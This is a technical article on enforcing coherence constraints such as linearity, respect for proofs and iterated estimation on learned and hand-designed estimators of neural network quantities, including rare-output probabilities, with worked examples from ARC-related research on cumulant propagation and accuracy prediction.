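# Enforcing coherence constraints on learned estimators of neural network quantities

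## Neural network quantities, estimators and coherence constraints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A *neural network quantity* is a number determined by the trained weights and a specified input distribution, such as the network's average output, its average loss (the penalty that training is meant to reduce), or the probability that it produces a particular output. The quantity is not random, but computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so people estimate it.

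A *coherence constraint* is a relation that estimates of different quantities must satisfy whatever the true values are. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one, and the average of a sum must equal the sum of the averages. A set of estimates that violates a constraint must contain an error, which can be detected without knowing any of the true values. People who write an estimator's rules by hand can build in some of these constraints, but a *learned estimator*, a model fitted to examples of networks and their measured quantities, is not guaranteed to satisfy them. Enforcing coherence means providing that guarantee through the model's design, its training, or a later correction of its outputs.

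### What sampling can and cannot measure

The smallest example is a network with one unit. The unit receives a number x from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), multiplies it by a weight w, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its expected output is |w|/√(2π), or about 0.4 times |w|. If the input instead has many independent standard Gaussian coordinates, each unit in a layer still receives a Gaussian number, and the same formula holds with the length of the unit's weight vector in place of |w|. The expected output of a network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of such terms. The formula no longer applies at the second hidden layer, because its units receive sums of ReLU outputs. These sums are not Gaussian, and they are correlated with one another because they depend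 on the same inputs.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take this as their central problem. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, alternates multiplication by a matrix of weights with a simple function such as ReLU. Given the weights θ of one particular network M, the task is to estimate

E[M_θ(X)], where X is a vector of independent standard Gaussians.

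The usual method is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws N random inputs, runs the network on each, and averages the outputs. Its mean squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N, so making the estimate ten times as accurate requires a hundred times as many runs. Wu and colleagues used 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion, to compute the reference values in their experiments, on networks only 256 units wide.

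This is tolerable for an ordinary average but not for the probability of a rare output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines *low probability estimation* as the problem of estimating Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where C is a formally specified yes-or-no property of the model's output and the probability is too small to estimate by sampling. If the event has probability p, then N samples contain pN instances of it on average. When p is far below 1/N, the count is almost always zero, so it can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

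For an event with probability p, the average of N samples has a typical error of about √(p/N), or 1/√(pN) as a fraction of p. Seeing the event takes on the order of 1/p samples, and estimating its probability to within ten per cent takes about 100/p. An estimator that always answers zero has an error of exactly p, which is smaller than √(p/N) when p is below 1/N. Sampling therefore does worse than answering zero in that range, as Wu and colleagues found when they measured it.

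Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a given token (a word or a piece of one) would be the top prediction of small transformer language models with one, two and four layers. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. In that many runs, the chance of seeing a token with probability 10⁻⁹ even once is about 1 in 15,000. They took the true values from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs, but even these yield only about four sightings of such a token, so the reference values are imprecise at the low end of the range. Wu and Hilton care about such small probabilities because inputs do not stay within the distribution on which people tested the model. A change in circumstances, or a user searching for a prompt that breaks the model's safeguards, can make a very rare input common.

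Knowing how a network works can make it possible to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has done most of the work on this problem, gives a simple example in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose that an output counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. This calculation depends on the conditions being independent. If they always held together, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times larger.

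Methods already in use carry the same risk. One of Wu and Hilton's estimators splits the activations in a language model's final layer (the numbers from which it computes its prediction) into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and recombines them in every possible pairing, so 65,536 real samples yield over four billion synthetic ones. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this can bias the method whenever the activations are not Gaussian.

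### Two kinds of estimator

Reasoning of this sort falls short of proof but is plainly better than nothing. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out to make it formal in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They presume that X and Y are independent if nothing suggests they are related, and so estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages. Mathematicians often reason this way. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if the primality of x and of x + 2 are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes below N that differ by two. This estimate needs only a modest correction. The same reasoning predicts equally many pairs of primes that differ by one, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The argument about even numbers overrides the first estimate. A *heuristic argument* in this sense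 is formal reasoning about a quantity, and later arguments may override its conclusion.

A *heuristic estimator* is an algorithm that takes such arguments into account. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines it as taking a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returning a number, G(Y | Π), which is its estimate of Y in light of Π. The paper compares it with a proof verifier, a program that checks whether a purported proof establishes a given statement. Neither searches for arguments itself, so G's estimate is only as good as the arguments it is given. Unlike a verifier, which needs a proof to check, G returns a number even when Π is empty. G takes a set of arguments because one heuristic argument may raise the estimate and another lower it, whereas a single valid proof is enough to settle a statement.

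The general-purpose G is hypothetical, but people have written estimators by hand for particular problems. One example is cumulant propagation, which Wu and colleagues use to carry a statistical summary of the activations from layer to layer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls such methods *mechanistic*. It has no exact definition of the word, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* offers a working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC illustrates the rule with a network that maps strings of n bits to numbers. A simple argument puts the network's average output at 0, but it outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it corrects the estimate for only the hundred tested inputs and still takes the rest to average 0. If the network does always output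 1, then on ARC's view there is a short explanation for this, and the estimate should change when someone supplies it.

To build a learned estimator, one instead measures the quantity for many networks by brute-force sampling, then fits a model that predicts the measured value from a network's weights or from statistics computed from them. In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, opened a competition to estimate the expected output of random ReLU networks. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allows any method, though ARC expects mechanistic ones to win. The accompanying dataset, Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd's *WhestBench 2026* (2026), provides material for fitting such a model, since it lists arrays of weights next to what appear to be the mean activations of the same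 networks.

At least one entry is already partly learned. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes an estimator for 32-layer networks that uses sampling for the first 31 layers, handles the last one analytically, and then applies a correction fitted in advance by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. How such hybrids compare with the other entries is not yet public. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that first-phase entries were still being re-evaluated when the second phase opened. Submissions for the second phase close on 17 October 2026.

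A learned estimator indirectly breaks ARC's working rule because, even if it never runs the new network on any input, it relies on that network being like the ones in its training set. In its plain form, it also maps weights to a number without taking Π as input. Rules about how estimates should respond to arguments therefore apply only to learned estimators built to accept arguments.

### The constraints

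Christiano and colleagues listed six properties in 2022 that a reasonable heuristic estimator should have. The first is hardly more than good manners. If the expression is simply a constant c, the estimate is c:

G(c | Π) = c.

This applies only to constants written explicitly. For example, G(2 | Π) must equal 2, but G(2·2 | Π) need not equal 4 until Π contains the multiplication.

*Linearity* requires that for all expressions X and Y and all numbers a and b,

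G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).

*Respect for proofs* requires that a proof of Y ≥ 0 can be turned into an argument π such that

G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π.

No later argument, however persuasive, may push the estimate below zero again. Together, the two rules also imply that provably equal quantities receive the same estimate. Suppose Π contains a proof that X and Y are equal. Then X − Y and Y − X are both provably at least zero, so the estimate of X − Y must be zero, and by linearity X and Y receive the same estimate. If the rule for constants is added, a proof that Y lies between two bounds also keeps the estimate of Y between them.

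The last step of an MLP multiplies by weights, so doubling the final weights doubles the true expected output, which can be proved in one line. An estimator that satisfies these rules and has this proof among its arguments exactly doubles its estimate. A learned estimator, however, receives two different arrays of numbers and may return any pair of estimates. If a language model always outputs exactly one token, its output probabilities sum to one over its vocabulary. Coherent estimates of these probabilities must also sum to one, even if every estimate is wrong.

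Two more of the six concern the handling of arguments. Adding an irrelevant argument π* should change nothing:

G(Y | Π, π*) = G(Y | Π) whenever π* has no bearing on Y.

Repeating or reordering the arguments should not change the estimate either. The requirement about irrelevant arguments remains informal, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of "irrelevant". The requirement about repetition and order holds automatically if Π is a set, since a set has neither, but not if a learned estimator reads its arguments as a sequence. The sixth property, also stated informally, is the presumption of independence, which says that if Π gives no reason to think X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)·G(Y | Π). In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that satisfied all six properties.

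They deliberately left one attractive property off the list, which is that every additional argument brings the estimate closer to the truth, or at least no further from it. They do not expect any estimator to have this property, because a valid argument can make an estimate worse.

### Twenty digits

The running example of Christiano and colleagues shows how this happens, and it also introduces the last two constraints. Take the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120, look at the sixth digit after the decimal point in each, and let Y be the sum of those twenty digits. Without doing any calculation, a sensible person treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The average is 4.5, and so

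G(Y | ∅) = 20 × 4.5 = 90.

Now let π₁₀₁ be a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5. It tells us about one digit and nothing about the other nineteen, so

G(Y | π₁₀₁) = 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5.

The next digit is 4, which takes the estimate back to 90. The third digit, 1, lowers it to 86.5, and the fourth, 9, raises it to 91. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. The first proof therefore made the estimate worse, moving it from 12 above the true sum to 12.5 above it, even though the proof was sound and the update was correct.

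What should be impossible is to foresee the direction of such a move. A Bayesian reasoner, who holds probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability theory, cannot expect to revise an estimate upwards, since a revision one can foresee is one that should already have happened. Christiano and colleagues carry this over to heuristic estimators as *iterated estimation*: for every Y, and for every set of arguments Π that includes all of Π′,

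G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G is the estimate given more arguments, and the outer G is a prediction of that estimate from fewer arguments. In the example, the estimate after π₁₀₁ will be 85.5 plus an unknown digit. Averaged over the ten possible digits, this is 85.5 + 4.5 = 90, which matches the present estimate, as the rule requires. Once π₁₀₁ is known, the forecast for the estimate after the second proof must be 90.5. The estimate then actually changes to 90, which doesn't violate the rule because the rule constrains only the forecast. An estimator that returned 90 now but forecast 92 for its estimate after the next proof would break the rule, because that forecast is already a reason to return 92.

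On its own the rule is easy to satisfy in a useless way. An estimator that ignores every proof and returns 90 for Y forever also forecasts 90 for itself, and passes. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a more searching condition, *error orthogonality*. For all expressions X and Y, and all sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is the estimate of another quantity X, made with no more information. The condition requires the two to be uncorrelated according to G's own estimates. If they were correlated, one could improve the estimate of Y by adding some multiple of the estimate of X.

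Let X be the sixth digit of √101, and suppose an estimator uses the proof π₁₀₁ when estimating X but still returns 90 for Y. Its later estimate of X will be the digit itself, and its later error on Y will be Y − 90. Before the proof arrives, these two quantities are positively correlated, because the digit is one of the twenty terms in Y. Their expected product is the variance of a random digit, 8.25, but error orthogonality requires it to be zero. Error orthogonality therefore detects the inconsistency, while iterated estimation does not. Linearity also detects it, because the sixth digit is known to be 5 and the other nineteen are still estimated at 4.5 each, so the estimate of Y should be 90.5.

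Both conditions require G to estimate its own output, which is a weakness because a program could check whether an expression has the form G(Y | Π) and, if so, return G(Y | Π′). This would satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat". Christiano and colleagues want the equality to follow from G's general behavior, and they leave open whether the trick still works for an estimator that must also be linear and respect proofs. The problem is more pressing for a learned estimator, since a model rewarded for satisfying the equation may learn only the trick. Christiano and colleagues also explore an alternative, multiaccuracy, which avoids self-reference by replacing the outer G with a true average over a distribution of problems.

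### Arbitrage

The traditional argument for requiring guesses about a fixed number to obey the laws of probability is based on betting. Alignment Research Center explains a subjective probability as the best guess a smart gambler with limited computing power would make about a fact, including a mathematical fact such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even. The estimate is then a price at which the gambler will both buy and sell bets on that fact.

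Suppose an estimator assigns probability 0.6 to the event that a network's output on a random input exceeds 3, and also 0.6 to the event that it does not. Each event has a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs, priced at the estimator's probability. A trader who sells both tickets receives 1.2 and pays out 1, because exactly one of the events occurs, and so keeps 0.2 whatever the network does. If both prices were 0.3, the trader could instead buy both tickets for 0.6 and collect 1. A set of bets that makes a profit whichever outcome occurs is an *arbitrage*, and its existence shows that the prices are incoherent.

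Christiano and colleagues describe an estimator that respects proofs but is not linear. It accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds as arguments and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far, so its estimates never fall outside what has been proved. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) correspond to the four possible combinations, so exactly one of them equals 1. The estimator gives each product ½, so the estimates sum to 2 when the products must sum to 1. Selling all four tickets at these prices brings in 2 and costs 1.

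The trader in these examples needs only the list of prices and no knowledge of the network. This makes coherence an appealing test, but it also means that coherent estimates can be very inaccurate. Prices of ½ and ½ offer no arbitrage even if the first event has a true probability of 10⁻⁹, which would make the estimate too high by a factor of 500 million. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, strengthens the test by letting traders bet over time as proofs come in.

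Coherence constraints are attractive for learned estimators because they can be checked on any network without measuring anything. Learned estimators depend on measured values, which sampling cannot supply for rare outputs. The first question is whether a trained estimator can be made to obey these constraints, both on networks like those in its training set and on unfamiliar ones. The second is whether its estimates would then be closer to the truth. Obeying the constraints does not guarantee this, since an estimator can give consistent answers that are all wrong.

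## Which constraints hand-designed estimators satisfy

Designers could write coherence into an estimator's rules by hand. But the hand-designed estimators built so far for neural networks satisfy some coherence constraints exactly and break others, even on networks with one or two units. Seeing why requires following the calculation through the layers.

### Carrying a summary from layer to layer

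These estimators all start with a description of the input distribution, use the weights to derive a description of the activations after each layer, and take the mean from the final description. They differ in how much information about the activations they pass from one layer to the next.

The crudest version tracks only means. Christiano and colleagues described it in 2022 as *mean propagation*, for circuits that add and multiply standard Gaussian inputs. Each input has mean 0, the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and the procedure treats the mean of a product as the product of the means. For an input z, it therefore estimates the mean of z² as 0, when the true value is 1.

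Wu and colleagues use the same name for a better procedure, which also carries the average variance of the units in a layer. Each layer takes four steps:

1. Multiply the vector of means by the weight matrix.
2. Estimate each unit's variance as the carried variance times the sum of the squares of its incoming weights.
3. Treat each unit as Gaussian with that mean and variance, and compute its mean and variance after the ReLU.
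4. Average the new variances into the single number to carry forward.

The third step has an exact formula. If a unit is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its mean after the ReLU is

μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point.

*Covariance propagation* carries the full table Σ of variances and covariances. Multiplication by a weight matrix W turns the means μ into Wμ and the table into WΣWᵀ, and both results are exact whatever the distribution. At the ReLU, the method again treats the units as Gaussian. It computes each unit's new mean and variance exactly under that assumption, and replaces the covariance Σᵢⱼ of two different units by

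Σᵢⱼ·cᵢ·cⱼ,

where cᵢ is the probability that unit i is positive. This is only the first term of an infinite series in powers of Σᵢⱼ. In a wide random network the covariances are small, typically of order 1/√n for n units per layer, so the later terms matter little.

*Cumulant propagation* tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and those of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. Mean propagation is therefore the case K = 1, and covariance propagation is the case K = 2. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, covariance propagation through a network with four hidden layers of 256 units takes about as much compute as 700 runs of the network, and in the basic algorithm each further order multiplies the compute by roughly the width.

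The estimator is linear at the output by construction, because it multiplies the estimated means of the final hidden layer by the same matrix that the network applies to that layer. Doubling the final weights therefore doubles the estimate, and the estimate for the sum of two outputs is the sum of their estimates.

Covariance propagation also respects some symmetries. Renumbering the hidden units, or multiplying one unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, changes neither the function the network computes nor the estimate. Mean propagation in Wu and colleagues' form does not respect the rescaling symmetry. Suppose that a unit in the next layer adds two independent hidden units, each with variance 1. Mean propagation correctly gives its variance as 2. After one hidden unit is rescaled, the hidden units have variances 1 and 100. The method averages these to 50.5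 and estimates the next unit's variance as about 51, although it is still 2.

### Equal quantities with unequal estimates

The output of a ReLU is never negative, so relu(relu(z)) equals relu(z) for every z. If z is standard Gaussian, both have mean 0.399. An estimator that is linear, respects proofs and has this proof among its arguments must give both expressions the same estimate.

Covariance propagation violates the constraint that applying ReLU a second time should change nothing. For a standard Gaussian input, its estimates of the mean (0.399) and variance (0.341) are correct after the first ReLU. It then replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. About a quarter of this Gaussian lies below zero, although the real activation is never negative. The second ReLU sets those negative values to zero, which raises the estimated mean to 0.485, 21 per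 cent too high. A third ReLU raises it to 0.520.

Besides refitting a Gaussian, keeping only the first term of the covariance series can also cause such errors. Let one hidden unit compute relu(z) and another relu(−z), and let the next layer subtract the second from the first. The difference is exactly z, which is Gaussian, so a ReLU applied to it should again average 0.399. But because the two units' inputs are exact negatives of each other, the first term gives a covariance of −0.25, while the true value is −0.159. The estimated variance of the difference is then 1.18 instead of 1, and the estimated final mean is 0.434.

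The same thing happens in circuits that compute with bits. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three random input bits. Its last gate is an XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and those inputs come from two AND gates, each equal to 1 with probability 3/8. An estimator that treats all gates as independent puts the probability that the circuit outputs 1 at

(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64.

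The true probability is 2/8, because the AND gates share an input and usually agree. The circuit outputs 1 only on the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where the second bit is 0 and the other two differ. For a circuit that checks these two conditions directly, the same estimator gives ½ × ½ = ¼, which is correct. The estimator therefore gives 30/64 and 16/64 for two circuits that compute the same function.

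None of these procedures takes arguments as input, so none can use a proof of equality. A programmer could add a routine that deletes redundant ReLUs before estimation, but it would catch only the patterns that someone had thought of. Respect for proofs requires an estimator that can use any equality once it has received a proof of it.

### Advice that leads to impossible values

Christiano and colleagues built an estimator that accepts a kind of argument, namely advice about which correlations in a circuit to track. It treats everything else as independent. With good advice, it can correct errors like the one above. But its probability estimates often fall below 0 or above 1, which the cruder estimator's never do.

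Three events are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose that exactly one of A, B and C occurs, each with probability ⅓. They never occur together, so the probability of all three is 0. Presuming independence gives (⅓)³ = 1/27, which is wrong but possible. Now track the correlations between pairs. Each pair has covariance 0 − 1/9 = −1/9, and if one sets the third-order cumulant to zero, the estimate becomes

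1/27 + 3 × ⅓ × (−1/9) = −2/27.

The estimated probability became negative even though all the added information was true. In circuits that add and multiply real numbers, Christiano and colleagues found that selective tracking can also give a negative estimate for the average of a square. In 2022, they called fixing this problem their research priority.

Surprisingly, the crudest method, mean propagation in its 2022 form, avoids this problem. It amounts to running the circuit once with every input set to 0, so it gives equal estimates for circuits that agree on all inputs and never gives a negative estimate for a circuit whose output is never negative. Monte Carlo sampling also satisfies both constraints if it uses the same sampled inputs for every quantity. For example, relu(relu(z)) equals relu(z) on each sampled input, so their averages are equal. In general, estimates that are all averages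 over the same distribution of inputs satisfy every linear relation that holds on each input. They can still contradict proofs about the true averages, such as the proof that z² has mean 1.

Covariance propagation doesn't guarantee this coherence, because it fits a new Gaussian at each layer and there may be no input distribution that would produce all the Gaussians at once. It is still far more accurate than the more coherent estimator that runs the network on a single input of zeros, which always returns 0 for a ReLU network without bias terms.

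### Starting from the rules

A designer could also start with the constraints and address accuracy later. Suppose the arguments are proofs of linear inequalities between quantities, such as Y ≤ 1 or Z ≤ Y, which together confine the unknown values to a region. Suppose also that the estimator assigns each quantity its average over that region, weighting all points equally. The estimator is then linear, because averages are linear. Its estimates also obey every proven inequality, because linear inequalities always define a convex region (one without dents), and the average point of a convex region lies inside it. Reordering or repeating the arguments does not change the estimates. The midpoint estimator of the previous section also respected proofs, but it was not linear. Given a proof that exactly one of the four products equals 1, the averaging estimator estimates each at ¼.

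Averaging over the region that the proofs allow also fails because irrelevant proofs can change the estimate. If we know only that Y lies between 0 and 1, the estimate is ½. We can always add a proof that some other quantity Z lies between 0 and Y, for example by defining Z as Y times an unknown number between 0 and 1. This adds no information about Y, but the region is now a triangle with more room where Y is large, and the average of Y over it is ⅔. With n such quantities the estimate of Y is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 98 irrelevant proofs raise it to 0.99. The estimator is still linear and still respects proofs, but anyone with enough time can raise the estimate to almost any value.

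These revisions are also predictable. Someone who knows that the next argument will be a proof of 0 ≤ Z ≤ Y can tell in advance that the estimate will rise from ½ to ⅔. Iterated estimation is meant to rule this out, but a programmer could make the estimator satisfy it "by fiat", using the exception that Christiano and colleagues described for questions about the estimator's own later output. The estimator would then return ½ when asked what it will estimate after the proof about Z, but return ⅔ once it receives the proof. This satisfies the equation, but the revision is still predictable.

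Linearity and respect for proofs make the trick harder to carry out. Let H be a copy of the estimator's program under another name. A request to estimate H(Y | Π) does not have the form that triggers the exception. But if the present arguments include a proof that H and G always return the same number, the two rules require the same estimate for H(Y | Π) as for G(Y | Π). The exception must therefore cover every expression that the arguments prove equal to G's later output, so a simple check of the expression's form is not enough. Christiano and colleagues warn that estimating G's output without an exception may also be unwieldy, because G is likely to be a complicated algorithm.

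### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a standard based on accuracy, the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that every network architecture M has a mechanistic estimator, and every setting θ of its weights has a short explanation π, such that the estimator does at least as well as sampling in about the same time. "Short" means no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ.

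A first version of the principle had a loophole much like satisfaction by fiat, since π could simply state the answer. ARC closed it by giving the network a second input c, called the context. The estimator must predict the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and a short π has no room for the answers to all the possible contexts. For every tolerance ε, the estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

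E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs.

This statement doesn't include the 2022 coherence properties, or even require the estimator to check that π is true. ARC argues that some facts have no short proof, for example that a training process tried many random settings of the weights and kept an unusually unlucky one. An estimator can only accept such a fact from the explanation without checking it. ARC considered a version with checkable explanations, but it would have to multiply the estimator's time limit by the length of θ, which is impractical for a large network.

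The reason to expect the principle to hold is that a surprising average should have a cause. Suppose a simple argument estimates a circuit's average output as 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling detects the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the gap comes from gates that share inputs, an explanation can describe this. If the circuit depends on only 10 of its 100 input bits and happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations, the explanation can list those 10 bits, and the estimator can check every combination.

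### Results on random networks

Wide networks with random weights were the first neural networks on which ARC beat sampling, and they suit cumulant propagation. Each unit adds up many weakly related terms, so its input is close to Gaussian. Structures like the redundant ReLU almost never arise by chance.

Wu and colleagues proved that, at any fixed depth, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU, and that ε² is at most of order 1/n². The error is averaged over random weights, so the theorem does not guarantee accuracy for any particular network.

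Their experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. They drew the weights from a Gaussian with variance 2/n and averaged the squared error over all outputs and five random networks. They measured compute in floating-point operations and divided the errors by the variance of a single output, so sampling with N inputs has an error of exactly 1/N. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they were less accurate than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, improved on plain sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

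The squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ on wide networks, as the theory predicts. It grew roughly as the K-th power of the depth, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. On narrow networks the algorithms did poorly, and a higher K could make them worse. Their advantage over sampling in number of operations does not always carry over to running time. ARC's code spends most of its time on a small, inefficiently written part of the calculation, and it often does worse than sampling when the two are compared by running time.

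Two details of the algorithm turned out to be essential, because without them the error stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider. One is to compute the variance of each unit after the ReLU, and its higher-order counterparts, exactly instead of with the truncated series. The other is to track one extra number when K is odd, which for K = 1 is the average variance carried by mean propagation. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that ARC found such details only because it aimed to beat sampling. This is some evidence that testing estimators against the truth is a better way to make them accurate than designing them for coherence.

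To study small probabilities, Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the unit's input exceeds 3. They ran the algorithm with K = 3 on 205 random seeds, using about as much compute as sampling 5,695 inputs. Sampling with that much compute fails for probabilities below about 2 in 10,000. The algorithm's typical error stayed under 30 per cent of the probability down to about 2 in a million, and it outperformed every alternative down to nearly 2 in 100 million. Below that, no method did much better than an estimate of zero.

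One alternative to cumulant propagation used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the unit's input, then computed the probability from a Gaussian. Also estimating the third cumulant from samples improved the result. Cumulant propagation did better still, because it computes the third cumulant more accurately than sampling can on the same budget.

The expansions behind these estimates can also produce impossible values. For an input with mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of s, the first correction to the Gaussian answer gives

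Pr[input > 3] ≈ 0.00135 + 0.0059·s,

which is negative when s is below about −0.23. Wu and colleagues scored their estimates by squared error, which hardly penalises a slightly negative answer when the true probability is tiny. For someone who wants to know whether a catastrophe has probability 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹², a negative number is no use.

These estimators were designed to be accurate, and any coherence they have on random networks comes from that accuracy. For example, if two quantities are equal and each estimate is within ε of the true value, the estimates differ by at most 2ε.

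### Products of random factors

ARC has used a similar method outside neural networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* deals with averages of the form

E_x[F(c₁, x)·F(c₂, x)···F(c_k, x)],

where the cᵢ are random and F is a simple function. If each factor is 1 when x lies on one side of a random plane through the origin and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of directions that lie on the right side of all k planes. If each factor checks one clause of a random logical formula, the average is the proportion of assignments that satisfy the formula.

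The method multiplies in one factor at a time. After each multiplication, it limits the size of the result by keeping only the components of the function that are most likely to matter once the remaining factors are multiplied in. ARC reports that the method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on both of these problems. It does worse than sampling on the permanent, a sum over all the ways of choosing one entry from each row and column of a matrix. The details are in working notes that ARC had been using internally.

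The same coherence constraints hold and fail here as in covariance propagation. For a single direction z, treated as standard Gaussian, the function "1 if z ≥ 0, otherwise 0" is replaced by its best straight-line approximation, ½ + z/√(2π). Multiplying by the original function again should change nothing and leave the average at ½, but the estimate is 0.41. Multiplying instead by the opposite function, "1 if z ≤ 0, otherwise 0", should give 0, but the estimate is 0.09. The two estimates still add up to ½, as linearity requires, because this kind of approximation is a linear operation. Each estimate is wrong because the straight line, unlike the original function, takes values other than 0 and 1. A higher-degree polynomial would reduce the error but require more computation.

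### Trained weights

All these guarantees are for random weights, and trained weights are not random. Alignment Research Center explains that its method starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the lowest-order departures from it, but that particular higher-order departures can matter much more in a trained network. Training could well produce mirrored units or redundant steps if they reduce the loss, and covariance propagation gives contradictory estimates on these structures.

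Wu and colleagues ran one small training experiment. They used gradient descent on covariance propagation's estimate of the loss to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide, both with four hidden layers. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with similar compute per step. They suggest this is because the estimator has good guarantees only for random networks, and because its errors are systematic, whereas sampling errors vary from step to step and can cancel out.

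As a remedy, ARC proposes giving the estimator advice, updated at each training step, that specifies which higher-order departures to track. The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC does not think this works quite as stated, because a network could begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to invert. A compact description of the weights might then give no useful information about what the network computes.

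The closest the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has come to a trained network is a perceptron with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work even in this case, because badly chosen second-layer weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest. Its alternative approximates the network by a polynomial and takes the coefficients as advice, which ARC believes could be learned alongside the weights. The remaining task is to sum an infinite series built from those coefficients, and ARC reported substantial but partial progress on this in 2025.

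## What ordinary training gives a learned estimator

Most learned estimators are for trained networks, where the hand-designed methods have no guarantees. They usually predict accuracy, the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly, which is a neural network quantity because the weights and the distribution of labelled inputs determine it. People usually fit these estimators by minimising squared error. Although this objective doesn't include coherence, the resulting estimators satisfy some coherence constraints but not others.

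### Predicting accuracy from weights

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained 119,981 small image classifiers on four datasets. Each network had three layers of 16 filters (small arrays of weights that slide across the image) and a final dense layer, with a total of 4,970 weights. They chose the activation function, learning rate and other training settings at random, and as a result many networks never did better than guessing. The best reached 56 per cent accuracy on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

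For each dataset, they fitted three kinds of predictor to 15,000 networks and tested them on the rest. The first, a logit-linear model, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and maps it to a value between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid. The second, gradient-boosted trees, adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. The third was an ordinary neural network. The most useful input was a set of 56 summary statistics: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and quartiles of each layer's weights, and the same seven numbers for its biases (the constants that a layer adds).

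Boosted trees using these statistics reached an R² between 0.984 and 0.993 on the held-out networks. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values, so the trees left less than 2 per cent of the variance unexplained. The logit-linear model reached only 0.727 on CIFAR-10. Boosted trees given the seven training settings and no weights still scored between 0.918 and 0.935, which suggests that much of the task is telling failed training runs from successful ones.

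On CIFAR-10, the scores imply a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points. For a network with 30 per cent accuracy, a test on about 1,000 labelled images would measure accuracy equally well. Unterthiner and colleagues expected such direct measurement to be a very strong baseline. They studied the weights mainly to learn about training, and secondarily to save computation.

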